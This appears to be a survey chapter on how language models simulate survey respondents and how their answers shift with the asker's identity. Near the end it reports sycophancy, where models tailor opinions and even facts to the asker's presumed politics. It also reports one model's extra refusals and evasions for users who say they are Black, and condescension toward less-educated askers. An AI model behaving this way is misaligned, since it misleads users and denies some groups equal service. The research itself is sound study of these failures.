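*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) tested models including GPT-6.1-Sol with demographic profiles. The answers moved in the right direction but too far, with a gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans that was 1.2 to 1.8 times the human one, depending on the model and the survey. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of answers at most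 7.6% of the time, while two GPT-6-sol respondents with matching profiles did so at least 46% of the time. Older models showed the same lack of variety.

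## Exaggerated differences between groups and too little variety within them

Simulated Democrats and Republicans often disagree more than real ones do, while the simulated members of each party agree with one another too much. These two faults are closely connected, and both can be present even when the overall result is correct. The same tendency can exaggerate a difference between the parties on one question and erase it on another, depending on how people's answers are split.

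### Variance between groups and within them

If each answer has a number, such as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. It has two parts. Let group $g$ make up a share $w_g$ of the population, and let its answers have mean $\mu_g$ and variance $\sigma_g^2$. With $\mu$ as the mean of the whole population, the total variance is

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_g w_g(\mu_g-\mu)^2 + \sum_g w_g\,\sigma_g^2$$

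The first sum is the variance between groups and the second is the variance within them. On a yes-or-no question, $\mu_g$ is the share $p_g$ of the group that answers "yes", and $\sigma_g^2$ is $p_g(1-p_g)$.

Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another group of equal size answer "yes". Each group's share is 0.10 away from the overall share of 0.50, so the variance between groups is $0.10^2 = 0.01$. The variance within each group is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. The table compares these people with a model that gives every simulated person the most common answer in their group.

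| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" in the first group | 60% | 100% |
| "Yes" in the second group | 40% | 0% |
| Topline | 50% | 50% |
| Variance between groups | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Variance within groups | 0.24 | 0 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The model's overall share of yes answers exactly matches the share among people. Its total variance must then match too, because the variance of answers to a yes-or-no question depends only on that share. But group membership explains all of the variance in the model's answers, compared with 4% among people. A researcher would discover this only by comparing the model's answers for each group with those of the group's real members.

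When a model gets the overall share of yes answers to a yes-or-no question right, too much variance between groups always means too little within them, because that share fixes the total of the two. On a rating scale, either error can occur without the other. Suppose women average 3.2 and men 2.8 on a five-point scale, and both groups use all five options. A model could have 80% of women choose 3 and 20% choose 4, and 80% of men choose 3 and 20% choose 2. Both averages would be right, but hardly any of the disagreement within each group would remain.

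### How one model can exaggerate some differences and erase others

If a model always gives each group's most common answer, shares of 60% and 40% in two groups become 100% and 0%, which makes the difference five times as large. Shares of 90% and 80% both become 100%, so the difference disappears. Milder overconfidence has a similar effect, as the last column of this table shows for a model that starts from the right percentages but triples the log-odds.

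| People in the two groups | Modal answers | Log-odds tripled |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% (20 points apart) | 100% and 0% | 77% and 23% (54 points apart) |
| 70% and 60% (10 points apart) | 100% and 100% | 93% and 77% (16 points apart) |
| 90% and 80% (10 points apart) | 100% and 100% | 99.9% and 98.5% (1.4 points apart) |

A model whose log-odds are three times too large exaggerates small differences between groups when about 30% to 70% of people say "yes", and understates them outside that range. Researchers would conclude that the model stereotypes if they tested it only on divisive questions, and that it ignores profiles if they tested it only on questions with broad agreement. This may partly explain why Taday Morocho and colleagues found that profiles barely affected answers to most survey questions but strongly affected answers to a few.

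Overconfidence of this kind exaggerates the percentages but doesn't change the order of the groups on a question, so the group most likely to say "yes" remains the most likely. If a model gets the order wrong, there must be another cause.

### Exaggeration and compression in surveys from 2026

In September 2026, Pew Research Center reported on an experiment that tested whether simulated respondents could duplicate the results of high-quality opinion polls. It used digital twins, simulated respondents built from extensive data on individual people. Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

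An overconfident model would produce both the exaggerated group differences and the near-universal answers that Smith reports, though these might seem to be opposite errors. It would overstate the differences between groups on questions that divide the public, and push everyone towards the same answer where most people already agree. Pew's results are consistent with this explanation but don't rule out others.

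The larger errors for particular groups matter because they can be hard to see in the overall result. If a group makes up an eighth of the population, a 20-point error in its answers moves the overall result by only 2.5 points. A client who buys a simulated survey to learn about that group would get a badly wrong answer, even though the overall result looks acceptable.

Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, shows more directly that models can exaggerate differences between groups on some topics and understate them on others. Three leading models answered as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income or employment. Ratto compared the answers with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, which covered seven topics from health to crime. On some questions the models exaggerated differences by education, sex and race, while on others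 they erased differences in people's access to services and other parts of daily experience.

The models' answers for each group were less accurate than simply assigning every group the survey's average answer. To see what this implies, let a group's true result differ from the average by $\delta$. Suppose the model stretches that difference by a factor $k$ and also makes an error $b$ that is the same for every group. The average misses the group's result by $|\delta|$, and the model misses it by

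$$|b + (k-1)\,\delta|$$

If $b$ is zero, the model is more accurate than the average whenever $k$ is between 0 and 2, so even estimating a difference at 1.9 times its true size is better than estimating no difference. But group differences in surveys are often small. If a group is 3 points above the average and the model overstates support in every group by 6 points, the model is less accurate than the average even when it gets the group difference right. Ratto's comparison therefore shows that these models' subgroup estimates are poor, but not how much of the error comes from misestimating the differences between groups.

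Ratto also found that the models rarely reproduced which groups differed most, and that two models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. Overconfidence alone would not explain these errors, so the models must also have had wrong information about some groups or failed to use the information they had. Accuracy was lower for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

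Models reproduce some group differences at about the right size. The base models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested came close to the real difference between Black and White raters in ratings of offensiveness, but not of politeness. Such results are specific to the model, question and attribute, so a researcher without human answers for comparison cannot tell which differences to trust.

### Answers that cluster on one option

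When a model's answers vary too little, too many of them often fall on the same option. *Answering the persona, not the person* measures this for Gemini and GPT-5-mini on nine survey questions. On average, the most common option received 30% of the human answers, 47% of Gemini's and 46% of GPT-5-mini's. The table shows four of the questions.

| Question | People | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
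| Can most people be trusted? | 19% | 43% | 33% |
| How confident are you in your ability to take part in politics? | 33% | 59% | 52% |
| How worried are you about climate change? | 44% | 55% | 50% |
| Do immigrants make the country a better place? | 27% | 33% | 28% |

The two models' answers clustered around different points. On whether most people can be trusted, Gemini's simulated respondents were less trusting than human respondents by 0.56 standard deviations of the human answers, and GPT-5-mini's were more trusting by 0.49. The average could be wrong even when the spread was realistic. GPT-5-mini's answers about immigrants varied almost as much as people's, but they were too favourable by 0.73 standard deviations.

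Even with detailed profiles, the simulated sample was less varied than the real one. These figures describe the whole sample, so we can't tell from them how much of the missing variety was between groups and how much was within them.

### What GPT-3.5 got wrong about party and feeling

GPT-3.5 Turbo showed both faults in 2023. Political scientists gave it the profiles of 7,530 participants in the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies and asked it to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 100, how warmly each person felt towards groups such as Democrats, Christians and immigrants. The overall averages were fairly close to the human ones, but the model's ratings varied far less. Its ratings of parties and ideological groups were also too extreme for partisan profiles, often by 10 to 20 points.

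The researchers then ran the same regressions on the human and simulated ratings to see how each personal detail related to people's feelings towards a group. Of the coefficients from the simulated data, 48% differed significantly from the human ones, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. A study based on the simulated answers would have been wrong about whether some details went with warmer or colder feelings.

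Too little variance also spoils the use that Argyle and colleagues recommended, which was to try out a study before paying for human respondents. The number of people needed to detect a change of size $\delta$ in answers with standard deviation $\sigma$ is roughly

$$n = 18.4\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

for a 99% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The political scientists considered a study of whether the hostility between the parties had grown since 2012. In the human data, the change was 7.8 points and the standard deviation was 31.4, so the study would need about 300 people. GPT-3.5's answers gave a change of 12.5 points and a standard deviation of 16.1, which suggests that about 30 people would do. Both the exaggerated change and the narrow spread make the planned sample too small.

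### Party as a stereotype

Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) write in their draft paper *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* that later research has mostly cited that experiment as evidence that models reproduce overall survey results well. They compare the answers of about 30 models (18 according to the abstract) with those of more than 17,000 people on 30 policy questions. The questions come from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study and cover subjects such as abortion, guns and immigration. They chose 2021 because they were reasonably sure that every model's training data extended that far, so the models had a chance to learn about the debates of the time.

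The best model, Claude 3 Haiku, gave the same answer as the matching person 72% of the time. Always choosing the majority opinion would have matched about 57% of the time, judging by the improvement Shor and colleagues report. The models had clearly learned something about who holds which opinion, but their errors were much larger within parties than in the whole sample. The table gives the median error across the 30 questions, in percentage points.

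| Model | Whole sample | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.4 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.9 | 10.4 | 11.2 | 29.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.7 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |

Of the five models, Gemini 3 Flash had one of the smallest errors for the whole sample but the largest for Republicans. This can happen when errors for different groups cancel out. Democrats made up 44% of the sample and Republicans 27%, so overstating support by 20 points among Democrats and understating it by 33 points among Republicans would leave the overall result almost unchanged.

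Every model in the study had a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats. This agrees with Pew's finding, although Pew used different questions and built its respondents differently.

Shor and colleagues used regressions to identify which details the models relied on. On every issue, party had far more influence on the simulated answers than on the real ones, and the other characteristics mattered much less. They conclude that the models mostly reproduce stereotypes of what each party's supporters believe. Relying on party is reasonable because it does predict policy opinions, but real Republicans disagree with one another and with their party's usual position more often than the simulated ones do.

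To measure polarization across all 30 questions, Shor and colleagues estimated each real and simulated respondent's "ideal point", the position on a single left–right scale that best accounts for their answers. The simulated respondents were in roughly the right order, and their positions correlated with the real people's at 0.70 to 0.76. But the gap between the parties was too large in 26 of 27 models. It exceeded the human gap by 94% for GPT-5 mini, 256% for Claude 3 Haiku and 271% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The median excess was 120% for small open models and 262% for commercial cloud models, so better models did not necessarily polarize less.

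These percentages partly reflect how ideal points are calculated. The method places people further from the centre when their answers fit a left–right pattern more consistently, so a sample with fewer mixed opinions will look more polarized even if each party's average answer changes little. The percentages therefore don't measure how much the gap on any one question is exaggerated.

The exaggeration may come partly from the training text. Shor and colleagues note that people also have a distorted picture of how polarized partisans are, and that online text contains much discussion of polarization. A model that learns what Republicans think partly from other people's descriptions of them could absorb that distortion, but none of these experiments tests this explanation.

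### Black Republicans and other rare groups

Supporters of simulated surveys often suggest using them for people who are hard to reach. Shor and colleagues argue that models do much worse for rare groups, such as Black Republicans, though they tested this only with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The last column of the table shows how often the model correctly predicted which side of an issue the majority of the group took.

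| Group | Real respondents | Average error | Right majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 16.5 points | 90% |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 points | 90% |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 points | 83% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 points | 50% |

The two measures give different results for Black Republicans. GPT-3.5 found the right majority on only half of the issues, no better than chance, yet its average error was slightly smaller for Black Republicans than for White ones. An error of 27 points is more likely to reverse a majority of 55% than one of 85%, so the model will do worse on the majority measure for a group with evenly divided opinions, even if its average error for that group is no larger. The human percentages also have a margin of error of up to 9 points, because they come from only 121 real respondents.

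The results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's. GPT-3.5's estimates were too poor to use for Republicans in general, not only for Black Republicans, and the size of the error had more to do with being Republican than with belonging to a rare group.

Models can understate disagreement even within a common group. Shor and colleagues cite Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, who describe models as "flattening" identity groups by misrepresenting the range of views within them and reducing complex identities to stereotypical traits. In the overconfidence example, tripling the log-odds would shrink a minority view from 20% of a group to 1.5%. Among 121 people, the number of dissenters would fall from about 24 to two, leaving a researcher almost nobody to ask about the reasons for that view.

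The order of the details in a profile also affected the results. Shor and colleagues took 200 respondents, put their details into 100 random orders and had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer all 30 questions for each order. The gap between the highest and lowest support for a policy was 6 points on the most stable question and 20 points on the least stable, which was about allowing abortion only in cases such as rape or danger to the mother's life. The gap was at least 10 points on 13 of the 30 questions.

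The gap between the highest and lowest of 100 results overstates the usual effect of order. The standard deviation across orders was between 1.3 and 4.0 points, so a researcher who chose one order at random would typically get a result about two points from the average. Part of that variation could come from random sampling of tokens. But many real differences between demographic groups are no larger than two points, so an unlucky order could easily hide one or create a false one.

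### Beliefs that fit together too neatly

Exaggerated group differences also make separate opinions look more closely related than they are. Suppose the two groups from the first example answer "yes" 60% and 40% of the time to each of two questions. Within each group, suppose the answers to the two questions have a correlation of 0.30. The covariance of the answers splits in the same way as the variance, so the correlation in the whole population is

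$$r = \frac{0.24 \times 0.30 + 0.01}{0.25} = 0.33$$

Now let the model triple the log-odds, so that the groups answer "yes" 77% and 23% of the time, and let it reproduce the correlation of 0.30 within each group. The variance within groups falls to 0.176 and the variance between them rises to 0.074. The correlation in the whole simulated sample becomes

$$r = \frac{0.176 \times 0.30 + 0.074}{0.25} = 0.51$$

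In the simulated data, group differences account for much of the correlation between the two opinions. Comparing only people from the same group lowers the correlation from 0.51 to 0.30 there, but only from 0.33 to 0.30 in the human data.

*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) found this pattern by comparing 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Barrie and Cerina gave the models demographic profiles and used 52 questions about attitudes. Political scientists use "constraint" to mean how strongly a person's beliefs go together, so that knowing one helps predict the others. Barrie and Cerina measured it in two ways.

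One measure is the share of the variance that the first principal component explains. This component is the weighted combination of answers that captures the most variation between people, and in political data it often resembles a left–right scale. If all 52 questions in the example above had the same correlations, the first component would explain 34% of the variance in the human answers and 52% in the simulated ones. The other measure uses the determinant of the correlation matrix, which is 1 when no two answers are correlated and approaches 0 as the answers become redundant.

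The simulated respondents' opinions on different issues were substantially more correlated than people's. Controlling for demographics reduced these correlations far more than it did for people, so demographics explained too much of how the simulated opinions fitted together. The models also overemphasized the main dimension of disagreement and missed secondary ones. For example, a simulated person tends to take one side's usual position on every issue, whereas a real person may favour higher taxes and oppose abortion.

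In the test by Argyle and colleagues, GPT-3's answers were about as strongly associated as people's, which seems to contradict this result. But GPT-3 was given a real person's other answers, which already contained the mixture of opinions that distinguishes people with the same demographics. Barrie and Cerina's models had to produce that mixture themselves.

Overly neat relationships can mislead a researcher who judges a result only by its strength. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) argues that simulated data should fail validation if its structure is cleaner than that of human data. It cites an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which the link between believing misinformation and intending to share it was stronger among simulated respondents than among real people. The simulation gave too much weight to people's attitudes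 and too little to their social networks, which accounted for most of the link among real people. A campaign based on the simulated result would focus on changing beliefs, when it might do better to consider whom people share things with.

### Combinations of answers that no model produced

A simulated sample can match the public's percentages on every question and still combine answers in ways that real people don't. Suppose half the public says "yes" to each of two questions, and each person gives the same answer to both. If a separate coin toss decides each simulated answer, the percentages will be about right, but about half the simulated respondents will say "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, which no real person did.

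Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, developed a measure for this problem. They treat each respondent's full set of answers as a point and find the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one. The distance between two respondents is the average difference between their answers. The "respondent coverage gap" (RCG) compares these distances with those between real people:

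$$\mathrm{RCG} = \frac{d^{95}_{H \to G}}{d^{95}_{H \to H}}$$

The numerator is the 95th percentile of the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated respondent. The denominator is the same percentile of the distance from each real person to the nearest other real person. A value near 1 means that the simulated sample covers the population about as well as another human sample would. The 95th percentile focuses the measure on people with unusual combinations of answers without making it depend on a single outlier.

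The study tested six models on 100 questions from the World Values Survey and 100 from the 2024 American National Election Studies. For each of several hundred combinations of up to eight personal attributes, it compared 100 simulated respondents with the real people who shared those attributes, so it largely tested variety within groups. The models answered one question at a time and saw up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers.

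For comparison, Kumagae and Kaneko built samples with simple statistical methods. One drew each answer independently from the real percentages. Another treated each group as a mix of just two types of people and drew answers independently within each type. A third, a Gaussian copula, also reproduced the correlations between pairs of questions.

| How the sample was made | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
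|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Same models, with the percentages on each question corrected | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Two types of people | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |

All six models covered real people less well than independent draws did, even though independent draws ignore every connection between opinions. Correcting the models' percentages on each question reversed this, so much of their disadvantage came from getting individual questions wrong. Even after the correction, the sample made of two types of people did better than the models on both surveys.

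The comparison favours the statistical methods because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they were then compared with. Building those samples requires existing survey answers, so their scores are best read as reference points. The six language models were also fairly small or inexpensive, and the two proprietary ones ran at their lowest reasoning setting.

The models failed in different ways. Kumagae and Kaneko also measured distances in the other direction, from simulated respondents to the nearest real person, and again divided them by the distances between real people. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.72 on the World Values Survey. Its simulated respondents resembled common types of people and missed those with less typical views. Qwen3.5-9B scored 1.21 on the election questions, which means some of its simulated respondents gave combinations of answers unlike those of any real person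 in the group.

Some results improved enough to come close to those of independent draws, or slightly exceed them, with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, with more reasoning, or when a model was shown all of the simulated person's earlier answers. No model in any setting covered real people as well as the Gaussian copula, which contains no information about what the questions mean.

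## When the details describe the person asking

When the details describe the person asking, facts and advice should usually stay the same, but recent studies show that answers shift with the asker's identity. Most average differences between groups are small, and their direction often depends on how the model learns who is asking.

### Errors, flattery and useful adjustments

A model sometimes gives different facts or a worse answer depending on who is asking. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that two models told women less often than men that they qualified for US government benefits. The eligibility rules did not depend on gender, so some of the askers were getting wrong answers.

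A model can also agree with the asker's supposed views instead of assessing the question, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. For example, it might answer that government should be smaller when a user says she is conservative, but that government should do more when a user says she is liberal.

Demographic details can also change an answer in useful ways. An 80-year-old may need a lower dose of a sleeping pill than a 30-year-old, and a benefit may be open only to residents of one state. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) gives the less obvious example of extreme tiredness with nausea, which is not an emergency for most men but is a heart attack symptom for many women.

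When a detail about the person asking changes a model's answer, the change is useful if the detail is a reason for the new answer, as age is for a different dose. The change is flattery if the only reason for it is that people like the asker tend to hold a certain view, and an error if there is no reason for it at all.

A demographic detail is also no reason to change the answer once the question states the fact that the detail would suggest. Age is a clue to work experience, but if the asker has already stated her experience, her age should not affect the salary a model tells her to request.

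Some adjustments protect the person asking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter limits on subjects such as sexual content and eating disorders for users whom the company knows or predicts to be under 18. Age is a good reason for these limits, but adults misclassified as minors will face them too.

### Advice that follows an earlier conversation

People rarely state their race when asking a chatbot a medical question, but the model's input often includes what they wrote earlier. Kearney and colleagues tested whether this earlier text alone could change the chatbot's advice. They took 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and people who had reported their own demographic details, and added a new question to the end of each. The questions covered medical symptoms, legal rights, benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. Nearly all required a yes,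 a no or a single number, and a doctor checked that the correct answers to the medical questions did not depend on demographics.

The models were Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 32 billion. In some subjects, more than half of the questions got significantly different answers for Black and White users, or for women and men. Both models suggested lower salaries to non-White users and were less likely to advise older users to see a doctor. Yet the largest average salary gap between ethnic or gender groups was only a little over $400.

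The share of questions with a statistically significant difference makes the effect look larger than it is, because with thousands of conversations even a tiny shift can be significant. For the medical and legal subjects, Kearney and colleagues also picked the questions on which each model was least certain, where answers are easiest to change.

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with three other models and a second set of conversations. Among the significant results, the average salary gap between the two most different groups was $360, and the largest was $571. In the other subjects, the largest gap in the share of "yes" answers was 4.9 percentage points, or about 2.5 questions out of 50.

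That last figure is a net difference, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. The small gaps show that no group had a large overall advantage, but more than two or three answers may have changed.

The advice varied far more between individual conversations than between demographic groups. Depending on the earlier conversation, the recommended salary could differ by up to $20,000 and the share of "yes" answers by up to 50 percentage points. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice better than the user's demographics did. For example, users who had been discussing a job search got different salary recommendations from users who had been discussing a trip.

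The models may not have inferred the users' demographics. Neplenbroek and colleagues had a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, guess seven characteristics of each user from one conversation. It did better than always guessing the largest group only for gender and English proficiency. So a gap between groups can arise because their members tend to talk about different things, without the model inferring anyone's race or age. Users get different advice either way, but hiding demographic details from the model would not fix a gap that comes from what they talk about.

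### Six ways of conveying the same identity

Weeber and colleagues tested whether the way a model learns about the asker changes the conclusion about bias. They call each way a cue and used six cues, in three pairs. The system prompt in the table is the set of instructions a developer places before the conversation.

| Kind of cue | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | In the system prompt | In the user's message |
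| Explicit statement, such as "I am 27" | In the system prompt | In the user's message |
| Earlier conversation | By a real person | By a language model playing a person |

Each cue conveyed one characteristic at a time: one of three genders, four racial or ethnic groups or three age ranges. Every combination of cue and group had five variants, such as five names or five conversations. The models were two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, along with GPT-4o mini. They answered 1,666 questions from four sources:

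- 500 of the advice and fact questions that Kearney and colleagues wrote
- 500 medical claims, half of them false, which the model had to judge
- 500 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute
- 166 requests for help with writing about political issues, which another model scored for the stance of the resulting text

Running each prompt three times produced about 10.5 million answers. The cues at first appear to agree closely, with correlations between them of 0.91 to 0.96. Correlations between models were lower, at 0.68 to 0.88.

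But these correlations mostly reflect differences between questions. A surgeon's suggested salary exceeds a cashier's under every cue, which pushes the correlation up whatever the cues do. Suppose the questions alone give the answers a standard deviation of 30 points, and each cue adds shifts with a standard deviation of 5 points that have nothing to do with the other cue's shifts. The correlation is still

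$$r = \frac{30^2}{30^2 + 5^2} = 0.97$$

Two cues can therefore correlate almost perfectly and still disagree about which group gets the better advice.

Weeber and colleagues tested directly for differences by gender, race and age on eight tasks, counting each of the five subjects from Kearney and colleagues as a separate task. That gives 24 comparisons per cue. Names in the system prompt produced a significant difference in one of the 24, conversations by real people in nine, and explicit statements in the user's message in 20. An auditor who used only names would therefore have called the models nearly unbiased and missed most of the differences that appeared with the other cues.

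Where the differences appeared also depended on the cue. Real conversations produced a difference in nine cases, and only two of those cases showed exactly the same difference with any other cue. Conversations often led to higher scores for Black users and lower scores for White users, but explicit statements had the opposite effect on the Reddit disputes and the political writing.

When the prompt stated the asker's age, older people got salary suggestions up to $5,000 higher, and advice to see a doctor over 10 percentage points more often. Kearney and colleagues had found the opposite using earlier conversations and questions from the same set, though they tested other models. When the prompt says the person is older, the model probably assumes more experience and worse health. The salary questions already gave the person's experience, so by the rule above the higher figure is an error.

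Explicit statements may have such a strong effect because the model treats them as requests to tailor the answer. Most people who mention their age just before a question want it considered. Prompts with explicit statements are therefore a poor substitute for ordinary chats, and Weeber and colleagues warn that they may exaggerate how much identity matters in everyday use.

Their own preferred cue, the real conversation, also has a weakness, because each group had only five conversations but the significance tests counted every answer as independent. If one of the five was about job hunting, its effect on the advice could look like an effect of race or age. Some of the nine significant differences may therefore not reappear with five other conversations.

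### Names, dialect and stated race

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* avoids the problem with raw correlations by first subtracting the answer that each question gets without any cue. It tests three models, including GPT-5.2, on health, salary and legal questions whose correct answers do not depend on race or gender. When names and explicit statements indicated the same racial group, the shifts they caused had a correlation of about 0.84. The shifts caused by African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak, correlated much less with those from the other cues, at about 0.49.

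The choice of cue affected the model's answers more than the choice of group. The same kind of cue shifted answers in very similar ways for Black and White askers (a correlation of 0.98), while different cues for the same group produced less similar shifts (0.66). In eight of nine combinations of model and subject, at least two cues led to clearly opposite conclusions about which race fared better. A test using a single cue would have found a different direction from the majority of cues in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender.

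The models often missed the cue. GPT-5.2 identified Black askers 99% of the time from an explicit statement, but only 10% of the time from dialect and less than 2% from earlier conversations. Its salary suggestions differed by about $1,200 between askers it took to be Black and those it took to be White, but its health and legal answers had no measurable link to the race it inferred.

Dialect can also change a model's answer even when the model doesn't identify the asker's race. The small model OLMo 2 7B never identified anyone as Black from AAVE, yet the dialect changed its advice more than it changed any other model's. It was presumably responding to the grammar and vocabulary.

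In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) examined refusals by having two open models complete 2,219 sentence openings about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the asker introduced himself as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, the asker gave no such details, and the instruction was in AAVE, Singaporean English or standard English.

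Of the two models, Qwen3-VL 8B never refused, while Gemma 3 12B refused 7.5 percentage points more often when the asker said he was Black than when he said he was White. Those two prompts differ by a single word, so this is the cleanest comparison in the study. Gemma almost never refused when dialect was the only sign of the asker's identity. Haq and Saldías conclude that explicit identity triggers safety filters and that dialect bypasses them.

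The refusals don't fit that explanation well. Of 1,743, only 38 were outright policy refusals, and the stated White profile produced the most of those. The other 98% were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt as if part of the request were missing. The stated Black profile drew 630 of these evasions, compared with 116 for AAVE and 95 for standard English with no profile. Because standard English also drew few, much of the drop from the stated Black profile to AAVE probably comes from removing the self-introduction, not from adding dialect. A placebo introduction that gave only the man's job would have settled this. The gap between the stated Black and White profiles remains, and it is a loss of service for Black users of that model.

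### Factual accuracy

Haq and Saldías built on an earlier test by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who placed short biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all answered less accurately when the biography described someone with less education, weaker English or a home outside the United States. They also withheld answers more often and were sometimes condescending. These are errors by the rule above, since a person's schooling does not change a scientific fact, although simpler wording might help such a reader.

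The three models are now far behind the best available, so the size of that effect today is unknown. Measuring it requires questions with known answers. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) compares the facts that models give to different people but does not check whether they are true, so a model that gave everyone the same false answer would get a perfect score.

### Computer code for different programmers

Code quality can be measured strictly because a program either passes its tests or fails. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave 1,055 programming problems to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They posed each problem once without a profile and once with each of 18 profiles, which combined three nationalities (Brazilian, Indian and Spanish), three genders, and either one or seven years' experience.

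The researchers tried five ways of presenting the profile and chose the one that made the model mention the person's background most. It began by saying that the model was assisting a developer with that background. Because this prompt was chosen to bring out an effect, a casual mention might have a smaller one. The researchers ran each prompt only once, after a small trial found little variation between runs.

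The profiles clearly affected the output. Gemini added a greeting such as "Hola" or "Namaste" in about two-thirds of cases, and a third of its outputs contained text in the developer's supposed native language. To measure quality, Gupta and colleagues checked whether each program passed all its tests, how well it followed style conventions and whether it had security flaws. They also used its length and complexity to compute a maintainability index, where a higher score means the code is easier to change.

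| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved without a profile | 67.6% | 36.7% |
| Problems solved with a profile, average | 66.0% | 41.2% |
| Profiles with a significant difference | 1 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Change in maintainability | −2.1 to −9.7 points | +0.2 to +1.2 points, not significant |

Gemini's score dropped significantly with only one profile, a nonbinary Indian developer with one year's experience, for whom it fell 3.6 points. With this profile, Gemini failed 78 problems that it had solved without a profile, and solved 40 that it had failed without one. But averaged over nationality and experience, its scores for women, men and nonbinary people are within half a point of one another, so there is little sign that Gemini writes less correct code for one gender.

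Much of GPT-OSS-120B's apparent improvement with a profile comes from finishing more answers. The model ran out of space before finishing 275 times without a profile and an average of 203 times with one. The published percentages are shares of all 1,055 problems, so unfinished answers seem to count as failures. Among finished answers, the model solved about 50% without a profile and 51% with one, a gap of about 1.4 points instead of 4.5.

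The largest effect was on the maintainability of Gemini's code. When the profile described a Spanish woman with one year's experience, the maintainability index fell by 9.7 points. A randomly chosen program written without a profile would score higher than one written for her about 76% of the time. These detailed results don't support the paper's abstract, which calls the differences negligible.

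Much of this could be a useful adjustment. Scores fell most for junior developers, and a beginner may want longer code with more explanation, which can lower the index. That reason does not apply to nationality, yet among junior women the Spanish profile scored 3.9 points lower than the Indian one. Gupta and colleagues point out that text in another language may affect the index, so this gap may not mean the code is worse either. Neither style nor security showed a difference of practical importance.

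### Opinions fitted to the asker's politics

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models tended to express the political views that a biography in the user's message suggested. Later results are less uniform. Kearney and colleagues found that both of their models gave older people more conservative answers to factual questions, and gave women and Hispanic people more liberal ones. For example, a model's answer on whether climate change is making extreme weather more common could depend on who was asking, which is a factual error as well as possible flattery.

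Flattery doesn't explain the whole pattern. Black users got more conservative answers than White users, although Black Americans mostly vote Democratic. Most of the Black users came from Africa, so American party stereotypes may not apply to them, and the topics they discussed may have affected the answers more.

Weeber and colleagues found that political questions and political writing were among the tasks that identity affected least, with significant differences in three of 18 comparisons for each. Their profiles gave gender, race or age but never a political party, so the study did not repeat the 2022 test.

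OpenAI has tested how its models respond to the slant of a question. According to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), the company found that GPT-5 stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. The slant of a question is separate from who asks it, so a model could pass this test and still tell a self-described conservative what conservatives supposedly want to hear.

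### A laboratory's test of its own models

OpenAI also checks whether its chatbot treats users differently because of their names. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) set out the idea of first-person fairness, which means fairness towards the person using the chatbot. Most earlier work on fairness concerned people whom a system judges, such as job applicants, but chatbot users more often want help with their own résumé than with screening other people's.

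OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a recent version of the test. The model answers a request such as "Write a fairytale" twice, once after the user gives a name more common among men, such as Brian, and once after the user gives a name more common among women, such as Ashley. GPT-4o then rates whether the two responses differ in a way that reflects a harmful stereotype. The test has over 600 prompts, which OpenAI chose because they drew biased answers from an older model, GPT-4o mini. GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

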